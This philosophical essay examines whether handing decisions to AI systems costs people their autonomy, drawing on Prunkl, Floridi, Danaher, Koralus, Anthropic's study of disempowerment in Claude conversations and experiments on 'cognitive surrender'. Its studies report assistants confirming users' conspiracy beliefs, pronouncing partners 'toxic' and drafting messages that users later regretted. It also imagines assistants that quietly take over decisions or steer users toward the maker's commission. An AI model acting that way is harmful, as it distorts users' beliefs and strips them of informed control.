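Prunkl's main example involves no machine at all. Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. He buys what he likes best or, ideally, what he thinks she would like. Sarah has delegated the decisions about what to buy, but she has hardly given up her autonomy, since nobody forced her to ask John or to eat what he bought. Prunkl thinks that this reasoning carries over to AI almost seamlessly. Her argument has three premises:

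1. A person gives up autonomy only by losing some of her authenticity or agency.
2. A person who delegates a decision voluntarily, and knows enough about what she is agreeing to, does not lose either by doing so.
3. Delegating to an AI system resembles delegating to a friend in the respects that matter here.

If all this is true, voluntary and informed delegation to an AI system is not in itself a loss of autonomy. Sarah exercised her autonomy by delegating, because she made a choice for her own reasons and carried it out. Prunkl's view is compatible with AI systems sometimes harming autonomy. A social media feed may manipulate people into staying longer than they would approve of on reflection, but the harm then comes from the manipulation, not from the mere fact that a machine chose what to show them.

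This is an easy case because Sarah can leave John's anchovies in the cupboard. She has delegated what to buy but not what to eat. If she had asked him to pick a flat and sign a two-year lease for her, she would have to live with his choice. Delegating that decision would still be her own choice if she understood the risk, but she would need to know much more beforehand. Sarah can guess what John will bring home because she knows him. A new user of a shopping agent may know only that most customers are satisfied, which is enough to let it buy groceries but far too little to let it sign a lease.

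Prunkl then supposes that Sarah really cannot find the time and has no choice but to ask John. Her request no longer seems quite voluntary, so one might doubt that she is acting autonomously. Prunkl replies that dependence is compatible with autonomy. We all depend on electricity and on other people, so hardly anyone would be autonomous if autonomy meant independence. In her view, what matters is whether a dependency is legitimate and morally defensible.

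She is right about dependence, but she does not say what makes a dependency legitimate, and her premise covers only voluntary choices. Legitimacy may depend on what took the person's options away. Sarah's workload had taken hers away before she spoke to John, and his help gives some of them back, since she now has dinner and a free evening. It would be different if a company had bought and closed the local shops and then offered her its delivery service. She would be just as dependent, but on the company that had removed her alternatives. We need evidence to tell how freely people actually choose to delegate.

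### Meta-autonomy and the power to decide again

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) ask for more than a voluntary and informed choice in *AI4People*, an ethical framework written for a European initiative. In medicine, autonomy means that patients decide about their own treatment, and they usually lose this power against their will because they lack the mental capacity to use it. But people who adopt AI give up some of their decisions willingly. *AI4People* therefore calls for a balance between the decisions people keep and those they delegate.

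They answer that people should always keep their meta-autonomy, a term they proposed. People may cede a decision when a reason such as efficacy outweighs the loss of control, but they should be able to take it back later, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. They should also know how the AI system would act in their place when they choose to delegate. Sarah's arrangement with John easily meets these conditions. The two-year lease might not, because she could not decide again until it ended.

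Floridi and colleagues drew partly on the Asilomar principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate. The full principle, which Conn quotes, adds that the purpose is to achieve "human-chosen objectives". The passage on meta-autonomy provides for taking a decision back, which the Asilomar principle does not mention. But it does not specify who sets the aims, so a person could satisfy it while letting a machine choose her goals, provided that she could stop.

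Floridi and colleagues require only that people can override a delegation "in principle", which may give them little real control. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher whom Conn interviewed in 2017, pointed out that trading systems and electricity grids already involve decisions too fast and complex for meaningful human control. A person can still shut such a system down, but cannot step in and make its decisions. Floridi and colleagues also warn that loss of skill in aviation could be dangerous if the automation fails, since a pilot who has forgotten how to land can do little with the right to take back control.

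In a footnote, Prunkl asks who the "humans" in such principles are, a question UNESCO leaves open. They could be users, operators, citizens or everyone, and each reading leads to radically different requirements for design and regulation. For a driverless taxi, a principle about users would call for a stop button within the passenger's reach, and one about operators would call for a control room. A principle about citizens would give the town a say in whether the taxis may drive there, but none of these measures would give the other groups what they need.

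The ambiguity also limits Prunkl's own argument. A bank that delegates its lending decisions to an AI system does so freely and loses no autonomy, but the loan applicant did not make that choice. Prunkl counts automated loan decisions among the cases that can undermine autonomy, because a refusal may close off much of what a person hoped to do. The premise about voluntary delegation is true of the bank but does not apply to the applicant, so the bank cannot answer her complaint by citing its own consent. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that the power to decide, and to decide again, is not equally distributed across society.

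### Reflecting on one's own desires

An older theory explains how a person can follow someone else's decisions and still be autonomous. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's own desires, and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order desires. For example, a smoker who wants a cigarette may also have a higher-order desire not to want one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives a similar definition and adds that this capacity lets people take responsibility for their desires and shape the direction of their lives. By this standard, a patient who, on reflection, wants to be someone who trusts her doctor can be as autonomous as one who checks every prescription.

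According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin also distinguished freedom, which concerns particular acts, from autonomy, which describes a person's state more globally, although others also speak of autonomy in one area of life. If he is right, delegating a single decision could hardly make anyone less autonomous. This supports Prunkl's view but also suggests an objection to it. Over a year, Sarah might delegate her shopping, then her menus, then her budget and then her weekends. She could agree to each step voluntarily and with good information, and still end the year making very few decisions about how she lives.

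This objection to the premise that a voluntary delegator loses nothing is only partly right. The number of delegated decisions is a poor measure of loss, because a surgeon who delegates everything at home may be saving her attention for the work she cares about most. Delegation becomes a loss when Sarah has so few decisions left that she no longer has occasion to ask what she wants. No single delegation would cause that, so she can't protect herself by examining each new one separately and has to consider them all together from time to time.

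### When delegating is reasonable

In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) study the strategies people use to avoid decisions or make them easier. Adopting such a strategy before the ordinary decisions arise is a second-order decision. A person may set herself a rule, such as never borrowing money, or follow a routine. She may also take small, reversible steps, such as living with a partner before deciding whether to marry, or delegate the decision.

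Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit propose that rational people try to minimise the sum of two costs, the cost of making decisions (*D*) and the cost of errors (*E*). Delegating is then better than deciding for oneself if:

*D*(delegating) + *E*(delegating) < *D*(deciding oneself) + *E*(deciding oneself)

Suppose a decorator spends three hours a month choosing where to order paint. If she values her time at €20 an hour and loses €10 a month through poor choices, deciding for herself costs €70. A purchasing program that takes half an hour to supervise and loses her €25 would cost €35. She is better off delegating, even though the program chooses worse than she does. Boredom, anxiety and regret also count against deciding for herself, but if she enjoys talking to suppliers, the three hours are less of a burden and delegating may no longer be better.

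A rule requires a lot of thought in advance and very little afterwards, while delegation usually requires little thought in advance and leaves most of the work to the delegate. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit therefore favour delegation when a trustworthy delegate is available and nobody can devise a workable rule, or when the person deciding is weak-willed or open to outside pressure. They prefer rules when people need to plan ahead, when an accurate rule is easy to write, or when it would be unfair to burden somebody else. They also warn that choosing a delegate takes effort, and that delegates can make mistakes, waste time or pass the decision on to a third party. The person who delegates can respond by demoting the delegate to an adviser or by keeping the power to end the arrangement.

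They were writing about human delegates, and only one of their two moral objections also applies to AI. When a husband leaves every household decision to his wife, she bears the burden he avoids, which they consider a possible injustice even if she agrees. A machine bears no such burden, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Their other objection is to abdicating responsibility, as when a parent leaves a child's drinking problem entirely to the other parent. Leaving it to a chatbot would be no better.

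This account supports Prunkl's claim that delegating can be an exercise of agency, because it shows how people use delegation to serve their own ends. But it measures whether a delegation is sensible, not whether it preserves autonomy. By its formula, delegating a decision to a system that made few enough errors would be sensible even for someone who would then lose all ability to make such decisions herself.

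### Habits, nudges and AI assistants

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), John Danaher examines whether software that people use for personal tasks, such as planning a trip or choosing a film, undermines their autonomy. He uses three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz: a person must have a reason she can understand for the choice, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation.

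Danaher thinks assistants mostly leave the first condition intact. An assistant may recommend a restaurant for reasons nobody can reconstruct, but its user still understands her own reason for relying on it. Assistants can help with the range of options, since people facing thousands of films may be glad of a shortlist. The danger is manipulation, because most assistants belong to companies with their own aims. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudging" for software that constantly adjusts the choices it presents based on what it learns about a person.

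This objection challenges the comparison with John, who has nothing to gain from Sarah's taste in biscuits. Danaher answers that people's preferences have always had outside sources, that the medieval Church had more power over ordinary Europeans than technology companies have, and that nobody has to use an assistant. The first point is correct. The second is not very reassuring, since few people would consider life under the medieval Church autonomous. The objection does not refute Prunkl, who requires that delegation be informed, but it makes that requirement harder to meet, because a user needs to know whom the assistant serves as well as how good its choices are.

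Danaher also considers whether relying on assistants dulls the mind. He reports an experiment by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues (2006) in which people solved a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Those whose software showed which moves were allowed were faster at first, but those without this help solved it more efficiently in the long run and remembered the solution better eight months later. Danaher accepts that skills fade, but denies that this is always bad. His bank's software now tracks his spending, a task he found mind-numbing and often failed at, and he saves more money as a result. He would avoid assistance mainly when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to spread to other tasks, and the practical benefit is slight.

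Danaher's most original contribution is what he calls the paradox of internal automaticity. Critics complain that assistants let people act without conscious thought, but habits do this too. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it, and a husband may answer "I love you" by reflex. If thoughtlessness is the problem, these habits are as bad as using an assistant. Critics can reply that people have more control over their habits. Danaher doubts this, because culture instils many habits, such as deference to social superiors. Still, the reply has some force, because a person's habits usually change slowly and through her own repeated actions, whereas a company can change an assistant overnight for all its users.

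In 2018 Danaher could say that assistants mainly recommended things and that people still chose. He also argued that automation weakens the link between a person's choices and what happens, a point that matters more now that agents can book and pay on their own. He imagines telling his partner that he has done the vacuuming when a robot did it. He can take credit for buying and using the robot, but not for the clean floor. This hardly matters for vacuuming, but a person who cares about cooking well does not achieve that by owning an excellent cooking robot, even if she bought it freely.

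### Skills and values that change unnoticed

Prunkl's premise about voluntary delegation concerns the moment a person delegates. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) examine what happens afterwards. They argue that decision support, in which an AI system advises a person who still decides, can erode autonomy within a particular field, such as medicine or finance, while leaving the rest of the person's life untouched. Autonomy in a field requires skilled competence and values that are authentically one's own.

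Their first concern is that AI systems give few signs of failure. A broken shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient has breathed during a scan. An AI system can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence, so people cannot tell when they should stop and think. This also counts against the comparison with John, who would probably ring Sarah if the shop had nothing she liked. The objection is a good one against relying on any particular system that fails without warning, but it does not rule out delegation in principle, because engineers can add warnings. Buijsman and colleagues suggest alerting users when a case differs markedly from the data on which the system learned. They also discuss NarxCare, an American system that looks for signs of opioid addiction in patients' purchases and can wrongly count painkillers bought for a pet as evidence. Flagging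 prescriptions from vets would help a doctor to see the mistake.

The loss of skill takes longer to appear. In one study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, students who reviewed each other's work gave more relevant and original suggestions with AI prompts, but wrote shorter and more generic comments once the prompts were removed. Buijsman and colleagues do not regard every such loss as harmful. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may not mind if she produces better code with an assistant. Their objection to the claim that voluntary delegators never lose agency therefore holds only for abilities that people still need, including the ability to judge whether the system is doing well.

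Buijsman and colleagues have a deeper concern, that AI could change people's values without their noticing. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant biased towards one answer. Participants tended to adopt the assistant's view, both in their texts and when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and only 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people cannot judge whether a change in their values suits them if they are unaware of it. They fear that repeated use could gradually replace a person's values with ones she would have rejected.

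If this happens, the premise that a voluntary and informed delegator keeps her authenticity is false, since she may have known everything else about the system but not how it would change her. The evidence does not yet establish that it happens. The experiment measured opinions on only one topic, social media, shortly after the exercise, and such opinions are very different from a person's core values. Buijsman and colleagues present the long-term effect as a hypothesis.

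Full delegation may also affect preferences differently from advice. Sarah does not read John's thoughts on food, so his opinions are less likely to influence hers. But she eats what he buys, and after a year she may have come to like anchovies. Prunkl lists adapting one's preferences to the available options among the risks to authenticity. Here it seems harmless, because Sarah could learn exactly how she acquired the taste and still enjoy it. It would be more troubling if she had stopped wanting to see her family because an assistant that managed her calendar kept postponing the visits.

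Buijsman and colleagues propose several remedies besides warnings. People and AI systems can work separately, as in a Swedish trial of breast screening in which a radiologist and an AI system each examined the images and either could refer a patient for further tests. Professionals can practise regularly without AI, as pilots do for emergencies. Designers can add "positive friction", small interruptions that prompt users to reflect, and can build systems that adapt to the values of different users. Working separately is not an option for people who want to be rid of a decision altogether. But Sarah could still practise by doing her own shopping every sixth week, which would preserve her skill and remind her what she used to buy.

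### Delegating what to want, whom to befriend and what to delegate

Prunkl's argument is most plausible when the delegated decision serves aims that the person already has, but some delegations concern the aims themselves. Floridi and colleagues approve of "self-nudging", in which people arrange to influence their own later behaviour, for instance by not buying chocolate when they are on a diet. An AI system can help with this. If Sarah wants to enjoy exercise and asks an assistant to arrange runs with people she likes, she is exercising autonomy by Dworkin's standard, because she is using the assistant to bring her first-order desires into line with a higher-order one.

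Suppose Sarah asks the assistant to decide what she should care about and to bring her to care about it. She agrees voluntarily and understands the plan. Afterwards she may endorse all her new desires on reflection, but only because the assistant has also shaped the standards by which she reflects. Critics of theories like Dworkin's raise a related problem, known as the regress objection. If a higher-order desire makes a first-order desire one's own, something must also make the higher-order desire one's own, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural from procedural responses to this objection, and counts Dworkin and Christman among the proceduralists. A procedural theory seems better suited to Sarah's case, because it can take account of how she acquired her standards.

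Letting a machine decide what to want is a real counterexample to the premise that a voluntary and informed delegator loses neither authenticity nor agency, because Sarah has agreed to lose her authenticity. Prunkl's conclusion can still hold if she limits it to decisions that serve a person's existing aims. The Asilomar principle sets roughly this limit by requiring that people choose the objectives.

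Friendship poses a different problem. Danaher discusses apps that send affectionate messages to a user's partner. The philosopher Evan Selinger considers these apps deceptive, but Danaher replies that somebody could sincerely dictate three messages on Monday and have the app send them at random times during the week. Danaher takes Selinger's other criticism more seriously, which is that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking of the recipient at that moment, and automation removes that attention.

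The same distinction applies to choosing friends. If Sarah lets an assistant pick the people she meets for coffee, she is doing much the same as a guest who lets the host decide the seating. If the assistant also decides whom she keeps seeing and writes her messages to them, she no longer has friends in the ordinary sense, because friendship consists partly in caring about a particular person. This does not refute any of Prunkl's premises. Sarah may remain fully autonomous, but she has chosen a means that cannot achieve what she wanted, and she is misleading people who believe they are hearing from her.

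Finally, Sarah might let her assistant decide which decisions to take over. A minister's chief of staff already does something similar by deciding every day which matters the minister needs to see, and Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that delegates often delegate in turn. The minister keeps her meta-autonomy as long as she can find out which decisions others have made for her and take them back. Sarah would have trouble finding out, because an assistant that decides both what to handle and what to mention could take over more and more of her life without her noticing, and she could not take back decisions she did not know it was making.

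The limited version of this arrangement is compatible with Prunkl's argument, because Sarah can still learn what has happened and end the arrangement. If she also hands over the power to take decisions back, she gives up meta-autonomy, even if she does so willingly. Whether people may give it up permanently is a further question. To stay within the limited version, she needs a complete record of the decisions that the assistant has taken over, and a fixed date on which she reads it. The record must include even the decisions that the assistant considers trivial, because she would want to decide for herself what counts as trivial in her life.

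## What makes the choice to delegate free and informed

Prunkl's claim that people can delegate without losing autonomy applies only to voluntary and informed choices. Whether a choice qualifies depends on whether the person knows she is delegating, understands roughly how the system will decide, has a workable alternative, and has not been manipulated or pressured into it. People can meet each condition to varying degrees, and some fail them without noticing.

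### Four conditions

An informed choice to delegate requires knowing that one is delegating, and people can delegate without realizing it. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* describes Moot, an app in which five AI personas debate a user's life choices and vote on them. A user who decides in advance to do whatever they vote for knows that she is delegating, even if doing so is unwise. But a bank clerk who always follows a credit score may think he is only taking advice, because there was no particular day when he stopped deciding.

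A person can understand how a system decides without knowing its mathematics. Someone whose savings app moves money whenever her balance exceeds €500 understands enough because she knows what the app is for, what information it uses and when it might leave her short of money. But suppose she asks a shopping agent to pick the best insurance policy, and it ranks policies by the commission its maker earns. She knows that she is delegating and could easily have chosen for herself, but she did not agree to a ranking based on commission.

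An alternative to an automated decision is workable if a person can bear the time, expense and discomfort it involves. German taxpayers have a workable alternative to automated assessment because they can ask for an official to look at the case. A tenant whose landlord accepts repair requests only through a chatbot that also rules on them does not, since her only alternative is to move out. The acne patients in Utah are somewhere in between. Their alternative is a long wait for a dermatologist, which is tolerable for a few spots but would not be for a rash that kept them awake.

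Manipulation distorts a person's judgment, while pressure leaves her judgment intact but attaches a penalty to one of her options. A company manipulates a hesitant customer if it shows her invented statistics about people who manage their own investments. A manager pressures his staff if he hints that nobody who drafts their own reports will be promoted, though they may understand their situation clearly. A friend who recommends a meal-planning program and mentions its faults does neither.

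### Personal decisions handed to Claude

The largest study of people handing personal decisions to an AI system comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used Claude models instead of people to read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

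Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her values, or her actions do not fit those values. Since transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment. The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary.

| Kind of potential | What happens | A severe case | Rate of severe cases |
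|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude could lead the user to false beliefs | Claude confirms that colleagues and government agencies are conspiring against the user | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands over moral judgments | Claude pronounces a partner "toxic", and the user accepts the verdict | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values | Claude writes message after message to a romantic interest, and the user apparently sends them unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

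Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, while mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was more common in conversations about personal topics, appearing in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development, the most common subject. Although severe cases are rare, Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

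Users mostly asked for what they got, with requests such as "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and seldom objected to the answer. Anthropic concludes that Claude was not overriding anyone's agency and that people were "voluntarily ceding it". This is right in that nobody made them ask, but it does not establish that they met the other conditions for a free and informed choice. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and potential disempowerment was more common among vulnerable users. Some users told Claude that they could not think for themselves and asked it to think for them. They knew they were delegating, but they may not have felt they had an alternative.

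### Approval and regret

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of approving ratings than average, but the share was below average when users showed signs that they had acted or judged against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives and love interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. Some said "It wasn't me," or that they should have trusted their intuition.

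People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, by contrast, still rated their conversations favourably. A user's approval at the time is therefore weak evidence that she delegated freely and with good information. Regret is better evidence because it follows reflection, but it may never come, and it comes too late to help her if it does.

Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, in which case part of what they measured is people getting what they want. But companies also train their assistants on human preferences, so an assistant could learn to take over decisions that its users would later wish they had kept. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not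 much change the share of such answers. Ordinary training of this kind therefore seems unlikely to make the problem much worse or to solve it.

### Deference and what transcripts leave out

According to Sharma and colleagues, deferring to someone is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that go against the values of the person deferring. Children defer to their parents, patients treat doctors as authorities, and some adults willingly enter relationships in which another person takes charge, and none of this is disempowering in itself. By this standard, letting John shop for her did not disempower Sarah, as long as he bought roughly what she would want.

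The distinction is sound, but it is about how an arrangement turns out, while the four conditions are about how someone entered it. A woman whose husband forces her to hand her finances to an excellent program might find every payment made as she wishes, but she would not have chosen the arrangement. Another woman might delegate freely, knowing the risks, and be unlucky. Sharma and colleagues come close to the four conditions when they warn that deference is more likely to do harm without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

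The grading can't fully distinguish deference from disempowerment. It counts a conversation as severe for action distortion if the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life, whatever the reasons. Some of the flagged users may be content and have thought carefully about which decisions they wanted to hand over. The rates therefore show how often people delegate in ways that could go wrong, and overstate how often delegation actually goes wrong.

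The figures for actual harm, by contrast, are probably too low. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in about 48 of every 100,000 conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in about 18. They found no such signs for value judgments. But a user who regrets a message may tell her sister rather than Claude, and someone whose values have shifted may never notice. Each transcript also covers only one conversation, so it does not show whom else the user consulted or whether she had decided beforehand to rely on Claude for this sort of thing. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, which could establish both.

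### The experiments on cognitive surrender

Laboratory experiments can at least control the AI system's answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a kettle and a cup might cost €22 together, with the kettle costing €20 more than the cup. Many people first think the cup costs €2, but it costs €1. Most participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey as much or as little as they liked. Instructions hidden from participants made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

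The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked without the chatbot. The others opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, so they would have done better without it on those puzzles. People with access were also more confident in their answers, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it.

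The second experiment had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The third had 450, some of whom earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns cover only participants who opened the chatbot at least twice.

| Condition | Puzzle without the chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
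|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no time limit | 47 | 80 | 20 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 33 | 71 | 12 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42 | 77 | 27 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64 | 85 | 41 |

Rewards and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, but it is impossible to tell which of the two was responsible because participants received both or neither. Even with money at stake, and often just after seeing the chatbot fail, people still followed its wrong advice most of the time.

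Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's judgment without examining it. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person uses the system as an aid but keeps thinking, as one does with a calculator. Across all the experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, 73% of their responses counted as surrender and 20% as offloading. In the remaining 7%, participants rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong.

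An older term, automation bias, refers to the errors people make because they trust a machine too much. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. Shaw and Nave use "surrender" more broadly, to mean a general disposition to stop deliberating.

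Shaw and Nave's experiments show that people's accuracy comes to depend heavily on the system's, but they are less convincing about what people are thinking when they follow its advice. Shaw and Nave counted a response as surrender whenever someone followed wrong advice, whether that person had copied the answer, read the explanation carefully and found it persuasive, or decided that the puzzle was not worth the effort. They also designed the chatbot to fail about half the time. Participants who had found ChatGPT reliable had some reason to trust it, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

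### Adopting an answer without thought

Someone who adopts an answer without thinking has chosen to delegate only if she decided earlier to rely on its source. A driver who decided last year to follow her navigation program does not think about it at each junction, but she is still delegating by choice, because her second-order decision covers every junction. A participant who opens the chatbot to check his reasoning, sees a fluent answer and types it in has delegated the decision without choosing to, because he meant to take advice and never agreed to accept the answer unexamined.

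When he opened the chatbot, he chose to consult it. He had not yet agreed to let it decide for him, just as a patient who makes an appointment with a surgeon has not yet agreed to an operation. The choice to consult does appear to have been real. Participants were free to ignore the chatbot, and in the second and third experiments a sizeable minority used it once or never. People who trusted AI less also used it less, as one would expect if they were choosing freely.

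The driver and the participant behave in the same way, so neither experiments of this design nor transcripts can distinguish them. To help distinguish them, researchers could ask participants at the start whether they want the chatbot's answers to count as their own, and then compare those who say yes with those who say no. If those who said no followed wrong advice just as often, cognitive surrender would clearly not be a choice. Until somebody tries this, it seems fair to treat thoughtless adoption as voluntary only where the person can point to an earlier decision that covers it. A person's decision to let an assistant correct her spelling, for example, does not cover letting it word her apologies.

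### Pressure at work

Few American employers require their staff to use AI. In SurveyMonkey's third-quarter survey (2026), 6% of workers were at companies that require it, 34% at companies that make it optional and 55% at companies with no official policy. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), based on 918 workers, similarly found that 4% were required to use AI, while another 26% said their leaders strongly encouraged it without requiring it.

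Encouragement to use AI can feel much like a rule to people with little power. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, surveyed 5,875 workers in March and April 2026. Of those early in their careers, 45% felt pressure to use AI. When asked about the source of such pressure, 38% of workers named their organisation's leaders, 36% their direct manager and 37% themselves. Only 15% had seen an employer use negative consequences to promote AI.

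Workers' preferences suggest that some use AI reluctantly. When Omni Calculator asked workers how they would do their core work if their employer let them choose, 42% said they would use AI only for small tasks and 22% said they would do the work themselves, even if it took longer. About a quarter had avoided AI for some task without telling their manager or team. These workers were able to refuse, but they may not have felt free to do so openly.

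These surveys measure the use of AI, and most use involves much less than delegating a decision. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring delegation. In its survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said that AI now handled at least one task they had previously passed to a coworker or contractor. In another survey, Epoch AI found that people whose employer pays for their AI subscription use AI more for work than people who pay for it themselves, but it could not tell whether employers or workers were driving the higher use.

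If an employer requires its claims staff to accept an AI system's rulings, the employer has delegated the decisions and the staff are carrying out its policy. This may be legitimate, since employers choose most of the tools people use at work. But the employer cannot then say that its staff chose to hand over their judgment.

Pressure that workers put on themselves is harder to assess. Suppose a colleague uses AI to finish twice as many reports, and the department starts to treat her output as normal. Nobody has threatened the worker who prefers to write her own, but if she keeps doing so, her output will now look low. Half of the workers in SHRM's survey said that AI tools had raised expectations of their performance. Such a worker seems to be losing her workable alternative rather than being coerced. Telling managers to stop pressing people would do little for her, but a realistic target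 for reports written without AI might help.

### Defaults

People also delegate because they never changed a default setting. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, discusses an employer who enrols all staff in a retirement plan unless they opt out. Staff can still opt out, but some stay in the plan only because they never looked at the form. Similarly, someone whose email program comes with AI sorting switched on may have delegated hundreds of small decisions before she learns that the feature exists, so she doesn't meet the condition of knowing that she is delegating.

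Making the feature opt-in would only set another default. Asking every user to decide would avoid this, but it would interrupt people who wanted to read their email, and nobody has time to decide on every feature of every program. Koralus therefore does not think that defaults in themselves undermine agency or autonomy. He also notes that some researchers found no remaining evidence that nudges work once they had corrected for journals' preference for positive results. A sensible rule would count a default as the user's choice once she has heard about it and could easily switch it off.

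### Koralus's dilemma

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people face a dilemma over AI assistants. Modern life involves more and more complicated choices, and people who make them without help may be overwhelmed and lose their agency, particularly if they compete with others who accept help. If they accept it, the assistant's designers can influence what they consider and in what light, so that their priorities are less and less their own, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

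Koralus worries most about assistants that steer each person differently. Everyone sees the same warning label on a sugary drink, so the public can argue about whether it should be there. If an assistant warns one user about sugar and says nothing to her neighbour, the two have no shared experience to argue about. He adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. An assistant that frames most of a person's choices could therefore change the standards she uses to make them, including the choice of whether to keep using it.

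His solution is to build assistants that behave more like Socrates, asking questions that help people reach their own judgments. That would suit someone wondering whether to change careers, but it offers little to Sarah, who wants to hand off a decision about biscuits and has no time to discuss it. She also needs it less. Her aims in routine decisions are settled, so she can compare what the assistant did with what she wanted and notice if it is steering her. The dilemma is much more serious for decisions about love, family and health, where Sharma and colleagues also found the most potential for disempowerment.

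Koralus also asks whose agent the assistant is. Hardly anyone would pay for an assistant that showed them gruesome health warnings they disliked, so he infers that many kinds of nudging make sense only if somebody other than the user controls the system. This is a good argument for assistants that people choose, pay for and can replace. But users gave higher ratings to the conversations Sharma and colleagues flagged, so a company that trained its assistant to hand decisions back might lose customers to one that did not.

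### Whether the standard is too strict

Hardly anyone meets all these conditions in ordinary life. Patients take pills without knowing how they work, tenants sign leases they haven't read, and people accept the first job they are offered because the rent is due. We generally respect these choices, so asking for more when someone hands a decision to an AI system can look like a double standard.

The objection is right that requiring full information would be absurd. But ordinary choices often come with protections that make up for what people don't know. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has considerable power over a patient, because the doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how she understands her own health. Doctors therefore receive ethical training, and their professional principles oblige them to respect the patient's wishes and act in her interest. She doesn't need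 to understand the drug if she has good reason to think that someone competent does and is on her side. Consumer law protects people in a different way. In the European Union, buyers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, which is most useful to those who did not read the description.

The same approach works for delegating to AI. The less a person understands about a system, the more she needs either an easy way to reverse its decisions or someone trustworthy who has examined it for her. Being able to return the tins is enough when a program reorders paint, but a flat can't be returned, so she needs someone trustworthy to examine a program she doesn't understand before she lets it buy one.

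Neither kind of protection removes the need for people to know that they are delegating. A right to cancel is no use to someone who does not realise that a decision has been made, so even a spam filter should put the messages it blocks in a folder that the user knows about. The protections also do not create an alternative where none exists. They may make the chatbot's rulings on repairs more accurate and easier to appeal against, and the tenant may be quite satisfied with them, but she still has not chosen the chatbot. The landlord therefore has to defend the rulings on their merits and cannot cite her consent.

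## When deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well

Some decisions may be worth making oneself, even badly. A person who stops deciding may lose the ability to judge, or the satisfaction of having achieved something herself. This may be so even if she delegates freely, understands what she has agreed to, and gets better results than she would have reached alone.

### Raz's test for following an authority

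In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the normal justification thesis he first proposed many years earlier, is that an authority is legitimate for a person if she follows the reasons that already apply to her better by obeying it than by judging for herself. A skier, for example, has reason to avoid avalanches. If the mountain rescue service judges the danger better than he does, he should obey when it closes a slope.

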